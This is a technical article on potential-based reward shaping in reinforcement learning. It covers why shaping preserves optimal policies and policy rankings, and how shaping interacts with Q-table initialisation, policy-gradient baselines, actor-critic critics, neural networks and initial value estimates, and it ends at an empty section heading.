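# How potential-based reward shaping affects learning under function approximation and limited training

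## What potential-based shaping guarantees

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer assigns a number, the potential, to every situation the program can meet, usually as a guess at how promising it is. Roughly, the program then earns extra reward for moving to a situation with higher potential and loses reward for moving to one with lower potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. Because their theorem concerns only the task, it does not limit how long learning takes or describe what a program has learned when training stops early.

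### Basic terms

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The usual model of the two is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are steps in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The exit is a terminal state, which means that reaching it ends the episode.

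The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 at step 2 adds 8.1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return over the starting states. An optimal policy has the highest possible J, and a task can have several optimal policies.

A policy's value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s.

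The agent has to estimate these quantities from experience. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, it keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate. The agent often explores with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

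A table is impractical when the states are camera images. Function approximation replaces it with a parameterised function, such as a neural network. All states share the function's parameters, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Training ends after a fixed number of environment steps or episodes, called the training budget. The learning process is the sequence of estimates, policies and collected data up to that point.

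### The theorem and why it holds

An agent that begins by moving at random in a large maze may wander for a very long time before it sees any reward. Extra rewards along the way can help, but they can also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle simulation in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

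The cure is to charge for the way back. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward for moving from s to s' the amount

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential. The agent trains on R + F, while the designer still judges it by R. Ng and colleagues proved that the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever the potential and whatever the environment. They also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some reward for which it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, later showed that the converse survives even when the designer already knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided the agent's actions can influence which state comes next. None of this makes every other bonus harmful. As Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward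 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the converse only denies other forms a guarantee across all environments.

The proof that shaping is safe takes a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

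γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a terminal state and Φ is zero there, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γⁿ shrinks to nothing as long as Φ is bounded, and the sum is again −Φ(s₀). The route has dropped out, and the agent's policy has no influence on where it starts. Averaging over starting states therefore gives, for every policy π,

J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where J' is the expected return under the shaped reward. Subtracting the same constant from every policy's score cannot change which one scores highest.

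Shaping can change the optimal policy if terminal states have nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with one decision and two goals. One goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the starting state has a potential of 0. With γ close to 1, the shaped return is about 110 for the first goal and about 1,000 for the second, so shaping reverses the optimal choice. Setting both goal potentials to zero removes the problem.

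A time limit leaves a smaller gap in the argument, because it can end an episode in a state where Φ is not zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate the effect for navigation tasks with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99. The potential left over at the cutoff is multiplied by γ³²⁴, about 0.04, so shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential. This could change the policies' ranking only if their returns were already close.

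The results below assume that the shaping term and the return use the same γ, and that Φ is zero at every terminal state. They also assume that Φ is a fixed function of the environment's true state, even where the agent sees only part of that state.

### A three-state example

Consider an example with three states in a row: Start, Middle and the terminal state Goal. In Start, the agent can go forward to Middle or wait. In Middle, it can go forward to Goal, which gives a reward of 10, or go back to Start. All other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy goes forward twice, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The shaping potentials are Φ(Start) = 2, Φ(Middle) = 6 and Φ(Goal) = 0. The table shows the Q-values and advantages of the optimal policy.

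| State and action | R | F | Q under R | Q under R + F | Change in Q | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 9 | 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Start, wait | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | 8.1 | −0.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.1 | −2 | −0.9 |
| Middle, forward | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Middle, back | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2 | 8.1 | −4.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 2.1 | −6 | −1.9 |

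Each Q-value falls by the potential of the state in which the agent acts. The Q-values of both actions fall by 2 in Start and by 6 in Middle, so the differences between actions in the same state don't change. In general, Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), so the advantage, Q − V, doesn't change either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves these identities for every policy. They hold because the potentials of later states cancel along any path that begins in s, which leaves only −Φ(s).

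The individual rewards are quite different, though. The reward for the step to Middle rises from 0 to 3.4, and the reward for the step into Goal falls from 10 to 4. In effect, shaping gives the agent part of the final reward early. A round trip from Start to Middle and back nets 3.4 − 0.9 × 4.2 = −0.38, so the agent can't gain reward here by going in circles, as the bicycle agent did.

### The whole ranking survives

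Shaping preserves the entire order of policies from best to worst, and the differences in J between them, because the equation J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] holds for all policies. Most accounts of the theorem cover only the optimal policies, including the 1999 abstract and *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides (Parr, 2024).

Keeping the optimal policy optimal is a much weaker property, as two imperfect policies for the three-state task show. "Half-wait" waits in Start with probability ½ at each step and otherwise goes forward. "Half-back" never waits in Start but turns back from Middle with probability ½. The last column of the next table is for a reward with a plain penalty of 2 per wait instead of shaping.

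| Policy | J, original reward | J, with shaping | J, with waiting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Half-wait | 8.18 | 6.18 | 6.36 |
| Half-back | 7.56 | 5.56 | 7.56 |

Going forward stays optimal in all three columns. But the penalty ranks half-wait below half-back, so an agent that had to settle for one of the two would pick the wrong one. Shaping preserves their order and the gap of 0.62 between them. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of the other policies too.

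*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the result that two rewards rank all policies of an environment identically only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, or some combination of these.

A policy therefore falls short of the best return by the same amount under the original and shaped rewards. Half-wait is 0.82 below the best policy in both cases. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the same property for objectives that also reward the agent for acting unpredictably. The percentage shortfall can still differ. Half-wait earns 91% of the best return under the original reward and 88% under the shaped one.

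The ranking also holds within any restricted set of policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar apply this to an agent that sees only a small window of the map around itself. The shaping terms cancel along each path, regardless of what information the agent used to choose its actions. By the same reasoning, if a neural network can express only certain policies, the best of those is the same with or without shaping, though training may not find it.

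### What the theorem leaves out

"Invariance" can mean that the same policies are optimal, that all policies keep their ranking, or that the learning process stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies stay the same, and the cancellation behind their theorem also preserves the ranking. Keeping the learning process the same is a much stronger requirement, because a shaped and an unshaped agent would have to take the same actions, gather the same experience and make matching updates throughout training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this happens for some tabular algorithms if the unshaped agent starts with Φ as its initial Q-values. It does not happen in general, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured large differences in navigation experiments.

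The theorem covers the expected returns of finished policies, not how an algorithm learns them. An algorithm learns from individual rewards, which shaping does change. Suppose the designer of the three-state task mistakenly gives Start a higher potential than Middle, with Φ(Start) = 6 and Φ(Middle) = 2. The advantages stay exactly the same, but moving forward from Start now gives an immediate reward of −4.2, compared with −0.6 for waiting, and the reward that makes up for this comes only at Goal. How soon the agent learns to move forward despite the low first reward depends on its update rule, starting estimates and exploration.

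The theorem also does not account for the data the agent collects or the class of functions it uses to estimate values. An agent collects its own experience, so if early rewards make waiting look good, an ε-greedy agent will mostly wait and seldom see what lies beyond Middle. Under shaping, a network has to fit V − Φ instead of V, and one of these may be much harder to fit than the other, although they imply the same advantages.

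*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the shaping theorem as a fixed-point statement, which concerns where learning would settle and not how fast it converges, and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states that shaped and unshaped policies converge to the same optimum but differ during learning. This result requires an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy. Tabular Q-learning does so, given unlimited exploration, but the shaping theorem does not give this property to an algorithm that lacks it.

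Finally, the guarantee does not account for the training budget. Parr acknowledges that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy remains unchanged. This is reassuring if the agent trains until it reaches that policy. If it stops after a million steps, it keeps whatever policy it has by then, and shaping may well have changed which policy that is, even though it does not change how policies rank against each other.

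## When shaping leaves the learning updates unchanged

A shaped agent can make exactly the same updates as an unshaped agent with one simple difference. Depending on the algorithm, the unshaped agent starts with different estimates, subtracts a baseline from its returns, or adds a fixed function to its network's output. Each equivalence holds only under certain assumptions.

### Tabular Q-learning: shaping as starting estimates

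Wiewiora's 2003 result concerns two Q-learners that keep tables. One receives shaping rewards and starts from ordinary initial Q-values, such as zero. The other receives only the original rewards, but its initial Q-values are higher by the potential of each state. Let Q' be the shaped learner's table and Q the unshaped learner's. At the start, for every state and action,

Q(s, a) = Q'(s, a) + Φ(s).

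Wiewiora proved by induction that this relation survives every update, provided that both learners process the same experience. Suppose it holds now, and the next experience is action a in state s, with reward r and next state s'. Each learner changes its estimate by the step size α times its error, which is the target minus the current estimate. The unshaped learner's error is

r + γ max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a),

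where the maximum is over the actions b in s'. Substituting the relation gives

r + γ max [Q'(s', b) + Φ(s')] − Q'(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s') is the same for every action b, it can move outside the maximum:

r + [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ max Q'(s', b) − Q'(s, a).

This is the shaped learner's error. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount, and the gap between them is still Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(s) = 1, Φ(s') = 2 and the reward is 0. The shaped learner's estimates start at 0 in both states. It receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its estimate for s rises to 0.4. The unshaped learner's estimates start at 1 in s and 2 in s'. Its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so its error is also 0.8 and its estimate for s rises to 1.4. The two estimates for s still differ by 1, which is Φ(s).

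The next table shows both learners over two episodes of the three-state task. The agent goes forward each time, the potentials are again 2 for Start, 6 for Middle and 0 for Goal, and α = 0.5.

| Step | Error of both learners | Shaped estimate | Unshaped estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 3.4 | 0 → 1.7 | 2 → 3.7 | 2 |
| Middle to Goal | 4 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 8 | 6 |
| Start to Middle | 3.5 | 1.7 → 3.45 | 3.7 → 5.45 | 2 |
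| Middle to Goal | 2 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 9 | 6 |

The last step of each episode depends on terminal states having zero potential. Both learners treat the value of Goal as 0, so the relation can hold there only if Φ(Goal) = 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive this rule from the equivalence in the same way in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

The proof assumes that the two learners have the same experience, but agents choose their own actions. Wiewiora's second theorem shows that the learners choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in the current state, because adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state leaves the differences unchanged. Greedy and ε-greedy policies meet this condition. So does softmax selection, which gives actions with higher Q-values exponentially higher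 probabilities. With the same random draws, the two learners then have identical training runs.

A rule for choosing actions that uses the size of the estimates would break the equivalence. After the single update above, an untried second action in s has an estimate of 0 for the shaped learner and 1 for the unshaped one. If they chose actions in proportion to these estimates, the shaped learner would pick the first action every time, while the unshaped learner would pick it only 58% of the time (1.4 out of 2.4).

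Wiewiora states that the result extends to Sarsa, which bootstraps from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Φ(s') cancels in Sarsa's update for the same reason. The result also covers versions with eligibility traces, which apply each error to recently visited state-action pairs as well as the current one.

Shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged only relative to an unshaped learner whose table starts at Φ. Relative to a learner that starts at zero, shaping can change learning a great deal, just as different starting estimates can. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) infers from Wiewiora's result that efficiency is unchanged, but omits this qualification, which its own formal proposition includes. The paper also calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict", but they are ordinary for a learner with a table and an ε-greedy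 policy. Wiewiora recommends that designers with discrete states initialize the table to Φ instead of shaping the rewards.

### Policy gradients: shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods do not need a Q-table because they adjust the policy's parameters directly. In the simplest version, the agent finishes an episode and then computes ∇log π(a|s) for each action it took. This is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The agent multiplies it by the return G that followed the action and adds the result to the parameters, so a higher return raises the action's probability more.

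Under shaping, the return from state s onwards is G − Φ(s), because the potentials of all later states cancel. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that this is the original return minus a baseline. A baseline is any quantity that an algorithm subtracts from the return and that does not depend on the chosen action. It has no effect on the average update in a state, because its contribution there is

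Φ(s) × Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Φ(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s) = Φ(s) × ∇1 = 0.

Action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this standard derivation for baselines in general. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) applies it to shaping and proves that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

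However, shaping does change individual updates and their variance. For example, suppose a task has one decision between two equally likely actions, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 8. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Φ(s) | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
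| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 20.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 24 | −7 | 8 | 0.5 | 56.25 |

A potential of 9, the average reward, removes all the noise, but a potential of 24 makes it much worse. Gupta and colleagues show that in a one-step task like this, a positive potential more than twice the reward of every action always increases the variance. They point out that this can easily happen when the designer follows Ng and colleagues' suggestion to use the optimal value function as the potential. Early in training the policy is poor, and its returns may be far below the optimal values.

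Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that shaping can affect policy-gradient learning in ways other than making the updates more or less noisy. They studied natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, on a problem with three actions. The actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy favoured the worst one. They computed the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, then tried baselines ½ above and ½ below it, which give equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the second-best action.

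The baseline matters because it affects the sign of the updates. If the return exceeds the baseline, the update makes the sampled action more likely, even if the action was bad. The agent then samples it more often and reinforces it again. A higher baseline makes more of the updates negative, which leads the agent to try other actions.

Chung and colleagues study a simpler problem with two actions, which earn rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Giving the only state a potential of −1 has the same effect as this baseline, because it raises the rewards to 2 and 1. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the wrong action. Chung and colleagues also prove that any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 leads to the right action. Two potentials can therefore preserve the ranking of policies and the expected gradient but still lead the agent to different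 final policies. Designers of navigation tasks often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which is a negative baseline of this kind. However, most modern algorithms also subtract a learned baseline of their own.

These failures are specific to natural policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for ordinary policy gradient in the two-action problem, though their experiments show similar differences between baselines. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports their account of the mechanism. It proves that the variance of natural policy gradient estimates is unbounded with or without a value baseline, and that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

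So the baseline argument guarantees that a shaped and an unshaped agent with the same current policy have the same average next update. Once their sampled updates differ, their policies differ too, so the guarantee no longer applies to the two agents.

### Actor-critic methods: identical errors if the critic shifts

Full returns are noisy, so most policy-gradient algorithms also train a critic, a learned estimate C(s) of the policy's value function. The policy is then called the actor. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error,

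δ = r + γC(s') − C(s),

which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. In the three-state task, if the critic's estimate for Middle is 8 and the agent steps to Goal for a reward of 10, the error is 2.

Now suppose the agent trains on shaped rewards with a critic C' that equals C − Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that its errors are the same:

δ' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[C(s') − Φ(s')] − [C(s) − Φ(s)] = δ.

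In the example, the shaped reward for the step into Goal is 4 and the shifted critic's estimate for Middle is 8 − 6 = 2, so the error is again 2.

The actor usually learns from a combination of several errors. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced, estimates the advantage of the action at time t as

δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the estimate is a single error and depends heavily on the critic. If λ is 1, it is the full return minus C(sₜ). Since shaping leaves every δ unchanged when the critic shifts by Φ, it also leaves the estimate unchanged for any λ.

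Schulman and colleagues describe their method as a form of shaping. If the potential is the critic C, the shaped reward r + γC(s') − C(s) is the temporal-difference error, and their advantage estimate is the sum of these shaped rewards under the steeper discount γλ. In this sense, a standard actor-critic agent already shapes its rewards with its own value estimates. A designer's potential adds only the information that the critic has not yet learned.

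Besides the shifted critic and zero potential at terminal states, Khabibullaev and Dandekar list two other conditions. First, when a time limit cuts an episode short, the algorithm must bootstrap from the critic's estimate of the last state instead of treating that state as terminal. Otherwise, the potential at that state will not cancel. Second, the algorithm must not normalise the rewards. Their own agents rescaled rewards during training, so the identity held only approximately in their experiments.

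### Neural networks: learning a correction to the potential

Wiewiora's proof relies on storing the estimates in a table, where each can change without affecting the others. An exact counterpart holds for neural networks if the agent adds a fixed function to the network's output instead of raising the starting estimates.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built agents of this type for a different purpose. They wanted several networks to disagree about states they had not seen, so they added a different random function to each network's output and never trained it. Their loss function also covers shaping if Φ takes the place of the random function. The agent's estimate is then f(s, a) + Φ(s), where f is the trainable network, and its squared error on the original reward is

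[r + γ(max f⁻(s', b) + Φ(s')) − f(s, a) − Φ(s)]².

Here f⁻ is an older copy of the network, which many algorithms use in the target for stability. Collecting the potentials gives

[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max f⁻(s', b) − f(s, a)]².

This is the squared error of f alone, trained on shaped rewards. The two losses are equal for all weights, so their gradients are as well. If both agents start from the same weights and train on the same data, they make the same updates. They also rank actions the same way, because Φ(s) does not depend on the action.

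A shaped network therefore learns a correction to the potential. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) describes the value function of an agent trained on shaped rewards as an offset from the potential. Its potentials come from planning heuristics, which estimate the remaining cost of reaching a goal. The paper notes that even a perfect heuristic needs correcting because it ignores discounting. If every step costs 1 and γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −63, but a potential based on the perfect heuristic would be −100, so the network would have to learn a correction of about 37. To avoid this, the paper discounts the heuristic before using it as a potential.

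Pre-training the network to output Φ and then training it on unshaped rewards is a different procedure. The agent starts with the same estimates, but the potential is stored in trainable weights, so later updates can overwrite it, even in states the agent has not visited. Pre-training also changes how the network responds to new data, because the gradient of a nonlinear network depends on its current weights. In a related comparison, Osband and colleagues found that adding a fixed random function worked significantly better than penalising the weights for moving away from random initial values. One reason they suggest is that initial weights strongly affect how a network trains and generalises, and a separate function lets the designer choose them with both in mind.

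With linear function approximation, the difference can disappear. Suppose the estimate is w · x(s, a), where x(s, a) is a fixed list of features and w is the list of weights. An update adds αδx(s, a) to the weights. If some list of weights u reproduces the potential exactly, so that u · x(s, a) = Φ(s) for every non-terminal state and every action, then

w · x(s, a) + Φ(s) = (w + u) · x(s, a).

If a shaped learner starts at weights w and an unshaped one starts at w + u, their estimates differ only by Φ, so they compute the same error δ. Both then add αδx(s, a) to their weights, which stay exactly u apart. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Those features can represent any potential, so Wiewiora's theorem needs no condition on Φ.

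If the features cannot reproduce Φ, no starting weights can imitate shaping. Wiewiora suggested in 2003 that shaping might help agents with a restricted representation of the state for this reason, but left the analysis to future work. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with a constant potential. They rescaled the rewards and wanted all of an Atari agent's value estimates to start at 1. Setting the weights directly would have required every state to have the same number of active features. Adding the complement of each feature would have ensured this, but would also have doubled the number of features from 28,672. Instead, they lowered every reward by 1 − γ, so that weights of zero corresponded to starting estimates of 1. This is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of 1, except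 on the step that ends an episode.

A constant potential adds the same constant to every reward. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extend Wiewiora's equivalence to neural networks for this case. They argue that adding the constant amounts to starting the network at a different value. Most networks end by adding a trainable number, the bias, to their output. Raising the initial bias by 1 therefore has the same effect on every later update as adding a fixed 1 outside the network, provided that training does not penalise large biases.

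A constant potential therefore has the same weakness as a raised bias. In a network, unlike in a table, updates for other states and actions can change an untried action's starting estimate before the agent tries it. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set the final bias of ten small networks to 3 and trained them on a few data points. After training, the networks' outputs away from the data were no longer near 3 and varied widely from one network to another.

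### Which premises fail in deep reinforcement learning

The actor-critic identity usually fails from the first update. The shaped critic would have to start at −Φ to match an unshaped critic that starts at 0. Rashid and colleagues note that common initialisation schemes produce value estimates around zero, and designers rarely change the scheme when they add shaping. Müller and Kudenko observe that adjusting initial values in deep reinforcement learning can be difficult and undesirable.

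The critic may also be unable to learn V − Φ later. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the critic saw only a small window around the agent, while the potential depended on the agent's position in the whole maze. Two positions with different potentials can look the same through the window, so no function of the window can subtract the right potential for both.

Designers break other premises to keep training stable. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. They used a discount factor of 0.99 for the returns but 1 in the shaping term, because the discounted version made learning unstable. This adds 0.01 × Φ(s') to the reward at every step, which does not cancel, and they acknowledge that shaping then loses policy invariance. Some designers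 also let the potential change during training, so shaping is no longer equivalent to using a fixed set of starting estimates.

The effect of an unshifted critic can be worked out from the formulas above. Let e(s) be the difference between the shaped critic's actual estimate and the C(s) − Φ(s) that the identity requires. Then

δ' = δ + γe(s') − e(s).

If both critics start at zero, e equals Φ, and the actor initially receives the full shaping reward as part of its error. Adding up the errors with generalised advantage estimation, and taking e as zero at terminal states, changes the advantage estimate at time t by

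−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²e(sₜ₊₃) + …].

With λ = 1, only −e(sₜ) is left, which is a baseline and so does not change the expected update. With λ below 1, the sum over later states remains, and those states depend on the action the agent chose. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values used in both the humanoid and the navigation experiments, the weights in this sum add up to about 0.83 in a long episode, with roughly two thirds of that on the next 17 states. Early in training, the actor's updates therefore directly favour states with high potential. This effect fades as the critic learns to subtract Φ. If the critic cannot represent V − Φ, part of e remains and can bias the actor's updates for the rest of training.

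## How initial estimates determine what early shaping rewards teach

Whether an agent repeats actions that earn positive shaping rewards and drops those that earn negative ones depends on its initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, as a single update shows. Designers usually add shaping to an agent whose estimates start near zero, and they expect it to do both.

### The first update

Suppose every entry in a Q-learner's table starts at the same value, Q₀. The agent takes action a in state s and reaches a non-terminal state s' where it has not yet learned anything. It receives the shaped reward R' = R + F. Every action in s' still has the estimate Q₀, so the target is R' + γQ₀. The estimate for a therefore rises only if

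R' + γQ₀ > Q₀, which means R' > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Müller and Kudenko base their analysis on this inequality. The other actions in s still have the estimate Q₀, so a greedy agent that returns to s picks a again if the estimate for a has risen, and an untried action if it has fallen.

In the three-state task, where γ = 0.9, going forward from Start earns 3.4 under shaping and waiting earns −0.2. If the table starts at 0, the threshold above which a reward raises an estimate is also 0, so one try of either action is enough to make the agent prefer going forward. If the table starts at 50, the threshold is 5. Both estimates then fall, and the agent has to keep switching between the actions to find out which is better. If the table starts at −50, the threshold is −5 and both estimates rise, so an agent that waits first will keep waiting until a random action moves it.

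Müller and Kudenko want the agent to repeat moves that raise the potential and to avoid the rest. Let r be the task's reward for an ordinary step, and let s' have a higher potential than s. Their conditions are:

- for the move up from s to s', r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀
- for the move back down, r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s') < (1 − γ)Q₀
- for staying in s, r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

They credit the original conditions to a 2009 paper by Marek Grześ and Kudenko. Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, gives a full account of the analysis. The original conditions concern only the sign of F, so they match the newer ones when r and Q₀ are both zero.

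### A perfect potential with the wrong starting values

Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function V* as the potential. In a deterministic task, the shaped reward R + γV*(s') − V*(s) is then 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action. An agent can use this seemingly ideal guidance only if its initial estimates are suitable.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25×25 grid, where the agent had to walk from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned a reward only at the goal. Every 500 training steps, they measured the average episode length over ten evaluation runs. Agents with initial Q-values of −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. An initial value of 0 led to fast learning, but performance took much longer to stabilise. A value printed as 0.01 removed this delay.

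The next table shows the first update in the starting corner for an optimal step and for a bump into the wall. The calculations use a goal reward of 1, a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the discount factor in their later grid experiments.

| Initial value | After an optimal step | After a bump | Greedy choice on the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9950 | 0.9946 | An untried action in both cases |
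| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00950 | An untried action in both cases |
| 0 | 0 | −0.00045 | After an optimal step, a tie with untried actions |
| −0.01 | −0.00995 | −0.01040 | Repeats the optimal step but not the bump |
| −1 | −0.9950 | −0.9954 | Repeats whichever action came first |

The printed value of 0.01 is probably missing a minus sign, because only a start at −0.01 has the intended effect. Müller and Kudenko call the value pessimistic, and they argue that the best starting value lies between zero and the negative shaped reward of a suboptimal action. An agent starting at +0.01 might also learn quickly, because its estimates would need to fall only slightly, but it would try every action first.

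### Good moves with negative rewards

Few designers know V*, so many use a rough measure of closeness to the goal. Such a potential can give the wrong sign to a small step in the right direction. Suppose r and Q₀ are zero, γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 10. A move that raises the potential by 0.05 earns

0.99 × 10.05 − 10 = −0.0505.

For a rise of δ to earn a positive reward, γ(Φ(s) + δ) must exceed Φ(s), so

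δ > Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ,

which is about 0.101 here. The discount removes 1% of the new state's whole potential, and a small gain cannot make up for that.

Negative potentials have the opposite fault, as these shaping rewards for γ = 0.99 show:

| Move | Φ(s) = 10 | Φ(s) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential rises by 0.05 | −0.0505 | 0.1495 |
| Potential stays the same | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Potential falls by 0.05 | −0.1495 | 0.0505 |

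Both columns rank the moves correctly and by the same margins, but they affect an agent whose estimates all start at zero differently. With the positive potential, every move lowers its own estimate, so the agent tries the alternatives before returning to the best one. The agent may keep repeating a bad move or standing still with the negative potential, because every move raises its own estimate.

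The larger the potential's magnitude, the more the potential must change between states for the shaping reward to have the correct sign. Wrong signs therefore appear near the goal if the potential is positive and far from the goal if it is negative, as Grześ found. Müller and Kudenko say the opposite, which contradicts their own formula for positive potentials. Their formula for negative potentials also has the inequality reversed.

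Grześ measured the effect with Sarsa agents in a corridor, a row of states where each step left or right goes the wrong way 20% of the time. The agents' value estimates started at zero, and γ was 0.95. The negative potential was minus the distance to the goal, and the positive potential was the maximum distance minus the current distance. When each step cost 1, the negative potential worked better than the positive one in a corridor of 32 states. With 40 states, the agent with the negative potential learned very quickly at first, but its paths grew longer again after about 200 episodes. In longer corridors it never converged, and some episodes lasted millions of steps. When the only reward was at the goal and the corridor had 32 or more states, the agent with the negative potential could not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

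The first-update condition predicts roughly where these failures begin. At n steps from the goal, a step away from the goal earns r + n − γ(n + 1). With γ = 0.95, this is positive only if n is above 39 when r = −1, or above 19 when r = 0. Beyond these distances, moves toward and away from the goal both raise an estimate that starts at zero, so the agent learns to go back and forth. Grześ found that starting the table's estimates at a higher value, such as 100, let the agent reach the goal again.

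The positive potential caused a milder problem. In a 128-state corridor with a reward only at the goal, the shaped agent was much faster in early episodes, while the unshaped agent was still exploring at random. In later episodes, the shaped agent was significantly slower than the unshaped one.

### Exponential potentials

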